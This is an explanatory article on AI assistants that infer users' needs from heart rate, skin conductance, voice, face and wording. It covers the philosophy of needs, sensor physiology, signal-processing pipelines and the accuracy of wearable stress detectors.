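# Inferring user needs from physiological and emotional signals in AI assistants

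## What it means to infer a need from the body

Some AI assistants estimate how a person is doing from their heart rate, skin conductance, voice, facial movement or wording. From that estimate, they infer that the person would benefit from help they have not requested. The discussion here is limited to assistants that serve the person they measure, such as a coaching app on someone's own smartwatch, rather than an employer's monitoring tool.

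A woman sitting at her desk at six in the evening asks her watch's assistant for a hard training plan, starting tonight. The watch measures her pulse at 88 beats a minute. That pulse is a signal, something a sensor measures. Stress, fatigue or excitement would be a state, a condition that the pulse may or may not reveal, and the assistant's estimate of that state is a reading. A need is something she is worse off without, whether or not she asks for it. If she is short of rest and has not asked the assistant to do anything about it, rest is an unmet need. Her request for a hard plan is her stated wish. The action is what the assistant does next, which could be giving her the plan, asking how she slept, or softening the plan without telling her.

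Each of these can fail while the others hold. A loose strap can make a pulse of 60 register as 88, even if she really is exhausted. The signal can be accurate but the reading wrong, because she ran up the stairs a minute ago. The assistant may correctly read that she is tense after a bad day but wrongly infer that she needs rest, when a hard run would settle her. She may need rest, but the assistant responds with a lecture that she swipes away. The assistant can also misunderstand her stated wish. If she meant a plan that starts next month, there was no conflict to resolve.

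Small errors add up along the chain from signal to action. If the signal, reading, need and action are each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 66% of the time. Errors can also cancel out. An assistant that mistakes the start of a cold for stress still gives good advice if it suggests an early night. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the reading was correct.

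### Where the idea came from

This research goes back to *Affective Computing*, a technical report that Rosalind Picard wrote in 1995 as an engineer at the MIT Media Laboratory and followed with a book of the same name in 1997. She defined the field as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". She argued that nobody can observe another person's emotional state directly, only expressions of it such as a smile, a tremor in the voice or a clammy hand. A computer could at best measure those expressions and infer the state that probably produced them. One of her models has three hidden states (interest, distress and joy), a probability of moving from each to the others, and a probability of each observable feature given the state. An algorithm then picks the sequence of states that best explains a series of observations. Picard also recognised that heart rate rises with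 exercise as well as emotion, so the computer would have to detect that its owner was climbing stairs. In a memoir also titled *Affective Computing*, Picard (2010) recalls that a journal rejected the paper and that one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine.

In 2026 several kinds of assistant attempt part of this inference. The health-coaching app My Heart Counts uses AI to fit its messages to users at different stages of motivation (Stanford University, 2026). MIT Media Lab's *PhysioLLM*, a research system, connects data from wearables to a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The closest match to the watch is the University of Pittsburgh's *Context-Aware AI*, a patent-pending design that would respond to a fitness request by suggesting rest if the user had slept poorly. It does not yet have a prototype. An expert in the American Heart Association's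 *What's the best way to use AI in your workout?* (2026) warns that AI cannot detect signs that someone needs a break. That is a fair description of a chatbot that receives only typed text, but it applies less clearly to one connected to a pulse sensor.

### Why not simply ask?

Asking is cheaper than sensing, and for many purposes better. The case for inference rests on people for whom asking fails.

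Some people do not ask for help when they could use it. A piano pupil who is about to give up, for example, may never say so. In a 1995 report, Picard imagines a computer piano teacher that monitors pupils for frustration, because frustration usually comes before quitting and the best human teachers redirect a pupil in time.

Others cannot name what is wrong, a difficulty called alexithymia. Picard's memoir illustrates it with Jodie, a young autistic woman who wore a wristband that recorded skin conductance. Jodie began to pace when she learned that an event where she was due to speak would start half an hour late. A friend told her that pacing was not helping. She thought it was, but she was not certain, so she stopped and made repetitive movements instead. Her skin conductance had fallen while she paced, and it rose during the repetitive movements. When the friend saw the data, he promised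 not to tell her to stop pacing again.

The sensor data matched what the person had said and contradicted an onlooker's view. The story is weak evidence because it covers one person on one evening, the repetitive movements came closer to the talk than the pacing did (which could have raised the curve by itself), and Picard co-founded the company that made the wristband. It does show that people hope to use such data for comparison with their own self-reports when they only half trust them.

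Some people cannot speak, or cannot say where it hurts. In *When patients can't speak, AI must learn to listen*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, Rajesh Subramanian, chief executive of embedUR, cites an estimate that 8.8 million Indians over 60 have dementia. He points out that care for people who cannot communicate depends on a nurse happening to notice a frown. He wants wearables to help, but concedes that heart rate alone is a poor proxy for pain, since a warm room or a stressful call will also raise it.

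The woman with the watch can speak for herself, and she has done so. Anyone who wants to justify second-guessing her has to claim that she keeps going when she should stop, or that she does not notice how tired she is.

### Needs, wants and preferences

She wants a hard plan. She may also have a preference, which is a ranking of one option above another, such as hills over intervals. Neither fact settles whether she needs rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* says that people often want what they do not need, and sometimes do not want what they need because they do not see its importance. It gives the eating habits of young children as an example.

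"She needs a recovery day" is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the day is for. She may need it to run a fast race in June, in which case the need disappears if she drops the race. The philosopher David Wiggins calls such needs instrumental. He contrasts them with categorical needs, the things human beings must have to avoid harm, where it would be odd to ask what they are for. Brian Barry thought the contrast changed little, because every need serves some further end and only the ends are worth arguing about. Whoever is right, an assistant that displays "you need rest" should be able to state what the rest is for, and avoiding injury justifies more insistence than hitting a June target.

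Everybody needs sleep, but only someone who has gone without it needs it now. Philosophers call the general need dispositional and the present one occurrent, and only the occurrent need gives other people a reason to act. The assistant therefore can't determine what this wearer needs this evening from general knowledge about training and recovery. That information has to come from the signal, if it is available at all.

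Some critics doubt that needs can be separated from wants. Refrigeration and internet access were once luxuries, and perhaps a need is just a want that society has come to expect everyone to satisfy. This doubt has some force for software with a built-in nightly sleep target, which may be based on real harm from lost sleep or only on convention. Even a real need does not always outweigh a want. James Griffin imagines a group of scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment that would improve their health. The equipment meets a need and the library only an informed desire, yet it would be strange to insist on the equipment when the scholars value the library more. The worry is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices without their consent and for their own good.

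### When is a pulse fast?

Whether a pulse of 88 is high depends on the person. Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020), in *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, analysed nearly 33 million daily values from 92,457 American Fitbit wearers. Individual average resting rates ranged from 40 to 109 beats a minute. Age, sex, body mass index and sleep together explained at most 10% of the variation between people, so norms for women her age would not help the watch much. Each person's own rate varied far less, by about 3 beats a minute in a typical week, although a fifth of wearers had at least one week with a swing of 10 or more.

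An assistant therefore needs to measure change against a personal baseline, which is the person's usual values. A heart rate of 88 is unremarkable if the wearer normally sits at 85, but may be meaningful if she normally sits at 60. The baseline also has to fit the circumstances. Fitbit's resting rate approximates a person's heart rate while lying in bed just after waking, so it is a poor baseline for someone sitting at a desk at six in the evening. Even with a suitable baseline, a departure from it does not reveal the cause. Quer and colleagues counted episodes in which someone's resting rate stayed more than two standard deviations above their own recent average, and found a median of three per person over up to two years. Without clinical records, they could not link the episodes to any change in health.

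Arousal is how activated a person is, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant they feel. Fury and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. According to *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, physiological measures capture basic dimensions such as arousal. In *Measures of emotion*, Mauss and Robinson (2009) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that emotional responses vary along dimensions like these more than they fall into separate states such as anger or fear. On that evidence, a fast pulse alone shows at most that the wearer is activated. To infer that she is stressed, the assistant needs other evidence that the feeling is unpleasant, perhaps from her words.

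It will sometimes be wrong, in one of two ways. A false alarm is a reading of stress, or an inferred need for rest, when there is none. A miss is a failure to detect one that is there. How much the false alarms matter depends on the base rate, meaning how often the state or need occurs at all. Suppose that over 1,000 evenings the wearer truly needs rest on 50, and that the assistant catches 40 of those while raising a false alarm on one in ten of the remaining 950. It then advises rest 135 times and is right 40 times, or 30% of the time. If she were a worse sleeper and needed rest on 300 evenings, the same assistant with the same error rates would be right 77% of the time. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic holds for any detector.)

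### What to check a reading against

Counting false alarms requires someone to know what the true state was, and researchers have three ways of deciding.

Self-report, a person's own account of an experience, usually given on a rating scale, is the standard measure of what that experience was like. *Multimodal prediction of trait emotional intelligence* lists among its known faults the wish to give a socially acceptable answer, the habit of regulating one's feelings, and a lack of emotional self-awareness. *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction* adds that the passage of time can distort answers.

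An observer, such as Jodie's friend, can judge the person's face, voice or behaviour. This works for people who cannot answer questions, but the observer sees the expression and has to guess at the state behind it.

Researchers can also create the situation themselves, with a sad film or timed arithmetic, and label the sensor readings as sadness or stress. The label then describes the emotion the experimenter intended to produce. Picard warned in a 1995 report that no situation is equally emotional for everyone, or for the same person every time. She wrote that a film clip of a student collecting his diploma makes most viewers grin, but not the mother whose son would have graduated that day had he not died the week before.

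The three standards could easily disagree about the same wearer, even if nobody is lying or careless. She may say she feels great while her partner thinks she looks worn out, and she may have enjoyed a timed arithmetic test that was meant to stress her. Mauss and Robinson found that experience, physiology and behaviour each vary for reasons of their own, which limits how closely they can agree, and concluded that emotion research has no gold standard. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know which standard it was measured against.

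Researchers draw opposite lessons from this. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* describes the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that people sort variable bodily sensations into categories like fear or anger, so the same emotion can come with quite different physiology. On that view, self-report deserves priority, and researchers urgently need to find out how biased it is. Picard (2010), in *Emotion research by the people, for the people*, wants the field to stop comparing averaged self-reports from laboratories and to study objective patterns in individuals' daily lives. For an assistant with a single user, the two positions overlap, because individual patterns still need labels. Unless the wearer supplies some of them, the software can detect that her Tuesday evenings are unusual but can't tell whether they are bad.

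All three standards also test only the person's state, not the need inferred from it. The wearer could report stress, look stressed, have had a stressful day, and still be right to go for her run. Evidence of whether she needed rest comes later, in how she sleeps or whether she gets hurt. Errors are hardest to detect in patients who cannot speak, who also have the strongest claim to this technology. They cannot report their own state, so the main remaining check on the sensor is the judgement of the same nurse it is meant to help.

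## How sensors and models estimate a person's state

Most of the body signals available to an assistant come from the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and blood vessels without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion, and its parasympathetic branch, which reaches the heart through the vagus nerve, slows the body down. Climbing stairs, digesting dinner and dreading a phone call all involve these nerves, so a change in any of these signals has several possible causes.

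### The pulse, and the gaps between beats

A smartwatch measures the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG). It shines light into the skin, where blood absorbs some of it, and a sensor records how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the wrist, so the returning light dips once per beat, and the watch can calculate a heart rate from several seconds of dips. Arm movement spoils the measurement because it shifts the sensor against the skin. *Optimization and pre-use suitability selection for wrist photoplethysmography-based heart rate monitoring* lists other influences that a wearer can't quickly change, including age, body mass index, skin tone and irregular heart rhythms.

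Heart-rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between successive beats. A healthy heart speeds up slightly on each breath in and slows on each breath out, so the gaps are never quite equal. For short recordings the usual summary is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Suppose four gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. The differences between neighbours are 50, −60 and 50, and the calculation runs:

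RMSSD = √[(50² + (−60)² + 50²) / 3] = √(8,600 / 3) ≈ 53.5 ms

Squaring stops the rises and falls from cancelling out. The average gap between beats here is 820 ms, which is a heart rate of about 73 beats a minute. A heart that beat exactly every 820 ms would have the same rate but an RMSSD of zero.

Heart rate variability (HRV) can be calculated from four gaps between heartbeats, but that is too few for a meaningful measurement. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) gives five minutes as the conventional minimum recording length, although researchers have proposed windows as short as ten seconds. *A Narrative Review of HRV Metric Selection for Applied Monitoring* (Esco, 2026) reports that one-minute recordings agree closely with five-minute ones at rest, but warns against assuming the same when the person's condition is changing quickly.

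A low RMSSD often counts as a sign of stress. RMSSD measures differences in timing between one heartbeat and the next, which come mostly from the vagus nerve. This is because parasympathetic nerves, such as the vagus, alter the heartbeat in under a second, while sympathetic nerves need more than five. Under acute stress the vagus nerve has less influence, so the beats become more even and RMSSD falls. *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* (Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which HRV tracked both acute and chronic stress. In *Monitoring stress and allostatic load in first responders and tactical operators*, a review of research on people such as police officers, HRV fell between rest and a stressful task in 17 of 21 studies.

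Inferring stress from a low RMSSD, as a watch must, is much harder than looking for a low RMSSD in people already known to be stressed, as those studies did. The police review found that physical exertion lowers HRV just as mental strain does. Ghazzal and colleagues describe RMSSD dropping below 5 ms during exercise at 50 to 60% of maximum oxygen uptake. It can stay low for hours after a hard session. An alcoholic drink lowers vagal measures of HRV within about an hour, and the effect can last into the night's sleep. A cigarette lowers them within minutes. A large meal can disturb these measures for a few hours, and a run of short nights can disturb them for several nights after normal sleep resumes. Caffeine is less predictable. It lowers HRV in some people who rarely drink coffee, has no visible effect in many who drink it daily, and raised one component of HRV in other studies.

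Some stressors also do not significantly change average RMSSD. In *Temporal dynamics of heart rate variability reveal stressor-specific autonomic patterns* (Villatte, Benesch and colleagues, 2026), thirty healthy young adults counted backwards from 1,022 in steps of 13 against a timer, listened to a noise that climbed to 90 decibels, and held a hand in water at 6.5 °C. Average RMSSD fell by 9.2 ms during the arithmetic but did not change significantly during the noise or the cold water, although the cold water did raise heart rate. When the researchers looked at successive 30-second windows, they found changes over time in all three tasks, so averaging hid some of the response. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the later ones might have had more effect if they had come first.

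A change in RMSSD can also be too small to detect from one person's readings. In *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task*, a memory test with added social pressure lowered RMSSD by about 3.5 ms, while the standard deviation between participants' typical levels was about 16 ms. Esco cites a measurement error of 5.3 ms for resting RMSSD across five days. By the usual formula (1.96 × √2 × 5.3), readings from two different days have to differ by about 15 ms before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A laboratory can detect a drop of 3.5 ms by averaging many people and many recordings, but a watch that compares one evening with the previous one usually can't.

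Optical (PPG) sensors add another error. An electrocardiogram (ECG) times the heart's electrical signal, whereas PPG times the arrival of blood at the wrist, after a delay that varies as the vessels tighten and relax. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Photoplethysmography-Derived Pulse Rate Variability Compared with Electrocardiography-Derived Heart Rate Variability*, pooled eight studies of RMSSD and found a small average discrepancy, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of those recordings came from people at rest or in controlled conditions, and the reviewers caution against applying the result to stress, exercise or daily life. In *Pulse rate variability is not the same as heart rate variability*, a study of 931 adults, the two methods differed by about 3 ms for people with cardiovascular disease, nearly as much as the effect of social pressure in the memory test.

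The gap changes with what a person is doing, so it does not cancel out when the assistant compares her with herself, as a constant gap would. *Quality in Question* tested four optical wearables and found that they agreed less well with the ECG while people did mental arithmetic, stood up, walked slowly or cycled. Mental arithmetic is a standard way to create stress in the laboratory, so the sensors did worse in the condition that a stress detector has to recognise.

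### Sweat, breathing and skin temperature

Electrodermal activity (EDA) can be measured because sweat conducts electricity. When sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands, the ducts fill with salty fluid and a small current passes more easily between two electrodes on the skin, even if no sweat is visible. *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* (Birkenmaier, Kanuganti and Stork, 2026) describes EDA as having an advantage over pulse because only the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system controls these glands, while both the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches affect the heart.

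The signal has a slow level that drifts over minutes to hours with general arousal, and fast peaks that respond to particular events, such as a slammed door. According to *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience*, a peak begins about one second after the event, or half a second after an intense one. It typically rises for one to three seconds and takes another two to ten to fall halfway back. Measuring a single peak therefore takes a window of ten seconds or more, and the peak means little unless the assistant knows what happened just before it. Detecting a change in the slow level takes minutes.

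Heat is the most obvious rival explanation. These glands mainly cool the body, and sweating often starts before a person notices being too warm. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* covers 30 studies that measured EDA to predict when someone will find a room uncomfortable. If the woman's skin conductance rises at six in the evening, the cause may be dread about the next day or a warmer room after the heating came on.

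Sensor placement also matters. *Detecting Emotions through Electrodermal Activity in Learning Contexts* explains that the sweat glands on the palms and soles are the ones researchers associate with behaviour. *Challenges and Opportunities in Collecting and Modeling Ambulatory Electrodermal Activity Data* contrasts the gel electrodes that laboratories typically put on the palm with the dry electrodes that people wear on the wrist in daily life. There is conflicting evidence on how reliable EDA is during movement. In *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements*, Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich (2026) found that under motion EDA separated the tasks more consistently than the other signals did, but they also cite an earlier study in which a wristband's EDA was unreliable during ordinary conversation. One likely reason for the difference is that their twenty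 participants rested their hands on the back of a chair while jogging on the spot, whereas people move their hands in conversation.

Breathing often becomes faster and shallower under stress. A chest strap can record it directly from the expansion of the ribs, and a watch can estimate it from changes in pulse rate. At twelve breaths a minute, a thirty-second recording contains only six breaths, so a stable rate takes about a minute to measure. Exercise, fever and lung disease all change breathing. Talking does too, so Villatte's participants typed their answers in silence to keep speech from disturbing their breathing and heart rate. An assistant that takes spoken requests has to measure these signals while speech is disturbing them.

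Breathing can also distort a popular stress measure, the ratio of slow to fast waves in HRV. The fast waves match 9 to 24 breaths a minute, and the slow waves match roughly 3 to 9. Many studies took a high ratio as a sign that the sympathetic branch was dominant, and hence of stress. Ghazzal and colleagues reject this interpretation because the vagus nerve and the reflex that regulates blood pressure both contribute to the slow waves. In a relaxation exercise, Brandebusemeyer's participants inhaled for 4 seconds, held for 7 and exhaled for 8, which makes about three breaths a minute. That pace moves the breathing rhythm from the fast waves to the slow ones, so the ratio can rise while the person is calming down.

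Skin temperature responds even more slowly. Sympathetic activity narrows the small blood vessels in the hands, so less warm blood reaches the surface and the fingers cool over several minutes. A watch measures temperature at the wrist, which is also affected by room temperature, long sleeves, a recent shower or a fever. This reading alone is weak evidence of stress, but it is more useful as a check on other signals. For example, a warm wrist and increased sweating together suggest heat rather than stress.

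### Eyes and brain activity

Pupils widen when someone is aroused or thinking hard, usually within a second or two. An eye tracker measures this with infrared light and a camera close to the eye. Light has a much larger effect on pupil size, so a dark web page can widen the pupils just as a difficult sum would, and a tracker that doesn't also measure brightness can't distinguish the two causes. Age, medicines and distance to the screen also affect pupil size. The same camera records gaze and blinking. Long, slow blinks suggest sleepiness, but measuring a useful blink rate takes a minute or more, and dry air or contact lenses can change the rate.

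Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the combined electrical activity of large groups of brain cells. Its rhythms tend to slow as a person becomes drowsy, and a few seconds of recording can capture the change. The voltages are only millionths of a volt, and a blink or a clenched jaw produces larger ones. EEG has still been important to research. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) names two widely used datasets, DEAP and MAHNOB-HCI, which include participants' ratings of their own emotions and which researchers have commonly studied through EEG and facial expression. Findings from these datasets don't transfer easily to someone at a desk whose only sensor is a watch.

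### Voice, face and wording

Voice, facial expression and wording can give some indication of whether a feeling is pleasant, which a pulse cannot. These signals are also much easier to control than a pulse, so they can show what a person wants to communicate but are easier to fake.

Tension in the throat and faster breathing tend to raise the pitch of the voice, and an agitated speaker often talks louder and faster. Software can measure pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses from a recording of a single sentence, but it needs earlier recordings to determine whether the person always talks fast. A cold, a noisy café or climbing a flight of stairs can change the voice in similar ways.

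Older voice assistants turned speech into text and passed on only the text, so "I'm fine" came through the same whether the speaker laughed or cried. A speech model works from the sound, cutting the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and converting each slice into a list of numbers. During training on large amounts of speech, the model learns to predict missing sound or the correct transcript, and the numbers come to represent pitch, rhythm and emphasis as well as the words. Developers can then take clips labelled "angry" or "sad" and train a small classifier on the numbers from those clips. They can also feed the numbers into a language model together with text, so that its reply takes tone into account.

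The labels in emotional speech datasets usually record what an actor meant to convey or what listeners agreed they heard, so a model can match them closely and still be wrong about how the speaker felt.

Facial analysis software locates points around the eyes, brows and mouth in a camera image and estimates which muscles have moved, often using the numbered "action units" of the Facial Action Coding System, a standard catalogue of facial movements. Other models assign an emotion label directly from the image. A few seconds of video are more reliable than a single frame, since a mouth halfway through a word can look surprised. Expressions don't always show how a person feels, because people also frown at small print or in bright sunlight and smile at colleagues they dislike.

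Wording is the easiest signal to collect, because the user has already typed it. Early programs counted words on a list, such as "hopeless" or "great". A language model uses the whole sentence and the conversation around it, so it can often tell that "this project is killing me" is not a medical emergency. Sarcasm, quotation and writing in a second language still cause mistakes. How the user types is another signal. A tired person may pause longer and correct more errors, but so may someone using a new keyboard. If a user writes "I'm exhausted but I want the hard plan", the assistant has a self-report without using a sensor.

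A multimodal model takes in several of these sources at once, such as a video with its soundtrack and transcript. This helps when the sources disagree. If a user says "I'm fine" in a flat voice after a long pause, her tone and the pause are reasons to doubt her words, but they don't show whether she is sad, bored or busy reading an email.

### From raw signal to reading

Different systems use much the same steps to turn a body signal into an estimate of a person's state. Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) describe a typical sequence in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*. They had built it for earlier studies and then ran it on data from 35 students.

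Their software first cleans the data. It discards heart rates below 30 or above 220 beats a minute and skin conductance (EDA) readings outside the range of 0.01 to 100 microsiemens. It also removes heart values too far from the median and smooths sudden jumps in EDA. Cleaning matters because small faults have large effects. If a sensor misses one beat, two normal gaps between beats merge into one of double length. In a five-minute recording with an RMSSD of 53.5 ms, this raises the RMSSD to about 81 ms and makes the wearer look unusually relaxed.

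Cleaning can also delete the changes the assistant needs to detect. Amin and colleagues removed heart values more than three median absolute deviations from the median. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a value from the median. If the median is 70 beats a minute and the deviation is 5, the rule removes everything above 85, including the woman's 88. Birkenmaier and colleagues had the same problem with EDA. Their software flagged 1,841 sudden steps in the signal as possible faults, then kept 1,323 of them because their rise and recovery times matched the known shape of a sweat response.

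Next, the software cuts the recording into windows. Amin and colleagues used 60-second windows that overlap by 45 seconds, so a new result appears every 15 seconds. Because neighbouring windows share three quarters of their data, one bad minute could produce four "stressed" results in a row, which makes them much weaker evidence than they look.

For each window, the software computes features, numbers that summarise the signal. For the heart signal, Amin and colleagues used the mean, the spread and the shape of the distribution. For EDA, they separated the slow level from the fast peaks, then counted the peaks and measured the area under the curve.

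The features then need to be corrected for the person's baseline, although some systems, including this one, make the correction before computing the features. A common correction is the z-score, which subtracts the person's usual value and divides by their usual spread. If the woman's evening RMSSD averages 45 ms with a standard deviation of 8, a value of 33 gives a z-score of −1.5, which is low for her. For a colleague with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 6, the same 33 gives +0.5, slightly above normal. Amin and colleagues instead scaled EDA from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest. This is simple with a finished recording, but a live assistant doesn't yet know how high the evening's highest value will be.

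A single calm moment makes a poor baseline. In *Heart rate variability in mental stress* (2018), Dimitriev, Saperova and colleagues measured 162 students at rest and during ten minutes of subtraction. The change during the task depended on the starting value, as regression to the mean predicts. Someone whose first measurement is unusually high will tend to have a lower one next, even if nothing has happened. An assistant that calibrates itself during an unusually restful minute will therefore mistake the wearer's ordinary state for stress. Esco recommends measuring repeatedly at the same time of day, ideally just after waking and before coffee, food or exercise, and using weekly averages rather than single values. That routine suits the woman's question about tomorrow's training better than her pulse at six in the evening.

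Activity matters as well as time of day, so *Resting State Heart Rate Variability in Depression* advises researchers to separate active periods from sedentary ones. A motion sensor makes this possible, although it provides no direct evidence of emotion.

In the last step, a model uses the features to estimate the person's state. A classifier picks a category, such as "stress" or "rest". Amin and colleagues used two classifiers: a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, and a random forest, which averages the results of 100 decision trees. A regression model instead produces a number on a scale, such as arousal from 1 to 9. According to *From Stress to Affect*, continuous arousal and valence are generally harder to predict from wearable signals than stress, because the responses are subtler and differ more between people.

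Most classifiers also give a probability, which is easy to misread. Amin and colleagues trained theirs to separate rest from stressful laboratory tasks, so an output of 0.8 means that a minute of data looks more like the tasks than like sitting quietly. The model has no category for carrying shopping or laughing at a video, so it classifies those minutes as either rest or stress. Even for the situations in the training data, 0.8 is trustworthy only if about 80% of the cases given that score are stress, which developers have to check separately.

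Some systems convert the probability into a score. Birkenmaier and colleagues map the probability that a wearer is stressed onto a scale from 1 to 10. A wearer who sees an 8 will probably think she is very stressed, but the score is based on the model's confidence that she is stressed at all. Mild stress with a clear signal could score higher than severe stress with a noisy one.

### Hand-made features, learned features and language models

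Experts chose the features in Amin's sequence by hand. Such features need little data, and a developer can see what led to a reading, such as six sweat peaks in a minute when the wearer usually has two. However, *From Stress to Affect* argues that hand-made features miss how a signal changes over time, which limits how well they work on new people. Villatte's results fit this argument, since the response to noise disappeared when the signal was averaged over the whole task.

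A neural network can learn its own features from the raw signal, but recordings with reliable emotion labels are scarce. Developers therefore increasingly begin with a foundation model, a large network that first learns general patterns from a great deal of data and then adapts to a task with a few labelled examples. PaPaGei and Pulse-PPG are foundation models for the optical pulse, and *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (2026) presents one for EDA. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) cites two studies in which models trained on speech extracted useful patterns from body signals, even though their training had included no such signals. This probably works because a pulse, like speech, is a wave with rhythm and sudden changes. The paper then uses such models to personalise stress detection by retrieval, in which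 the system looks up stored examples similar to the new one instead of retraining for each wearer.

Developers can combine hand-made and learned features. Birkenmaier and colleagues joined 20 hand-made EDA features with 32 learned ones and reported that the combination beat either set alone. That comparison is hard to trust because the threshold for counting a sweat peak depended on whether the experimenters had labelled that part of the recording as stress. The features therefore contained information about the label, which a wrist-worn device would not have in everyday use.

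A language model can perform the last step of the estimation. Other software first summarizes the sensor data in a few lines, such as "heart rate 88, usual evening rate 70, slept 5 hours 10 minutes, no exercise in the past hour", and adds them to the user's message. The language model can then combine these numbers with information a pulse classifier doesn't have, such as a race in June or a difficult meeting that the user mentioned at lunch. This helps because many errors in interpreting a pulse come from missing context.

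The language model can't correct errors in the summary of sensor data it receives. If the software missed a heartbeat or averaged over a climb up the stairs, the model receives a wrong number with no sign of the fault. It may also turn a doubtful estimate into a confident sentence. "Your body is showing signs of stress" reads the same whether the estimated probability was 0.55 or 0.95, so a careful developer would pass the probability to the model and have the assistant express it.

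### What consumer devices measure

Much of this hardware is already in consumer products. Google's Pixel Watch 2 has an optical pulse sensor, an electrodermal activity (EDA) sensor and a skin thermometer. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found that it tracked heart rate and skin temperature well during activity, although all the devices they tested were less sensitive to small differences in mental effort. They preferred research devices for detailed analysis because consumer watches often limit access to raw data.

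Smart glasses collect a different set of signals. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) lists twelve models released between September 2023 and June 2026, from companies including Meta, Xiaomi, Huawei and Snap. Each has three to six microphones, and nearly all have a listed camera resolution of 8 to 16 megapixels. The cameras face outwards, so they record what the wearer sees around her but not her pupils or most of her face. The microphones can pick up her voice and words, which makes it possible to analyse her tone, but the specifications don't show whether manufacturers do so.

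Xu and colleagues note that makers of watches, fitness bands and smart rings promote HRV for recovery assessment, training readiness and lifestyle guidance. Estimating readiness is a narrower task than judging whether someone is stressed, and it can draw on a whole night's sleep, when the wearer lies still. Manufacturers don't disclose their formulas, and Ghazzal and colleagues warn that differences between those formulas make devices hard to compare. A wearer who switched brands could get a different score even if her body hadn't changed.

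## How accurate readings of stress and emotion are

Two developers can test the same stress detector on the same dataset and honestly report accuracies of 55% and 99.9%, mostly because they set aside different recordings for testing.

### New people and familiar ones

Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, showed how large the difference can be. They used WESAD, a public dataset that many researchers use to test stress detectors. It contains recordings from 15 people aged 24 to 35. Each person wore a chest sensor for one laboratory session with neutral, stressful and amusing parts. Oliver and Dakshit cut the recordings into one-second pieces and trained a small neural network to identify which part of the session each piece came from. They did this separately for the heart's electrical signal, skin conductance, breathing, temperature, muscle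 activity and movement in each of three directions.

The researchers' first test, called leave-one-subject-out testing, estimates how accurate the network would be for a new customer. They train the network on 14 people, have it classify the fifteenth, and repeat this until each person has been left out once. Accuracy ranged from 55% with temperature to 83% with the heart signal, and was 75% with skin conductance.

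Even the 55% accuracy overstates performance. The network that used temperature had an average recall (the share of each condition's pieces that it identified correctly) of 34%. A network that always gave the same answer would average 33% over three conditions, but its accuracy could still look good if the condition it chose filled much of the session.

In the other test, the network trained on the earlier part of each person's data and classified the later part, so its training data included everyone it was tested on. Accuracy was between 99.73% and 99.95% for every sensor, an average gain of 28 percentage points with the same network and the same 15 people.

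Oliver and Dakshit warn against concluding that a watch needs only a week or two with its owner to become almost perfect. WESAD has one session per person, so the training and test data come from the same room, strap position and afternoon, and some test segments come from the second right after a training segment. The network may have learned what stress looks like in this person, or only what the stressful part of this recording looks like, and single sessions cannot show which.

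Some of Oliver and Dakshit's other results make the less favorable explanation more likely. Each direction of movement gave over 99.7% accuracy on its own, although a motion sensor doesn't measure the heart or the sweat glands. One second of data also contains only one or two heartbeats, while a single sweat response takes ten seconds or more. A network trained on heart signals could even classify skin temperature without retraining, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Oliver and Dakshit see this as compatibility between signals that all respond to stress, though they add that it doesn't prove the signals share a common pattern. But a second of heartbeat data looks nothing like a second of temperature data, so it is hard to see what physiological information the network could have carried over.

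A fairer test of personalisation would train a model on a wearer's data from one day and test it on data from a later day. Oliver and Dakshit recommend that researchers collect repeated sessions for this purpose. Until they do, 55 to 83% is the better estimate of accuracy on the first day with a new watch, and WESAD can't show how much accuracy would improve after that.

### The same people, another study's detector

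A detector may also have to work with different hardware and in a different place from those in its training data. Amin and colleagues measured how much these changes reduce accuracy. In their study, 35 students wore several devices at once while they rested for ten minutes, then counted backwards in sevens, sat through sudden loud noises and held a hand in ice water.

They reported their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen stressful minute a higher score than a randomly chosen restful one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on how many of the minutes were stressful.

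For each student, a detector trained on the other students used heart and skin signals from the Empatica E4, a research wristband, to separate arithmetic from rest. Its median AUROC was 0.953. A tool the researchers had trained on data from earlier studies had a median of 0.723, with the middle half of the students between 0.401 and 0.964. For at least a quarter of the students, this tool did worse than chance (0.5) and tended to rate sitting quietly as more stressful than arithmetic.

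The problem seems to be with skin conductance readings from this wristband. A version of the tool that used only heart signals scored 0.913 on it. Adding skin conductance lowered the score, whereas on the laboratory's wired equipment it raised the median from 0.794 to 0.999. The two versions also used different kinds of classifier, which may explain part of the difference. The tool also worked well with heart signals from other devices, reaching 0.961 with a chest strap and 0.968 with a Garmin Forerunner 55s, an ordinary running watch.

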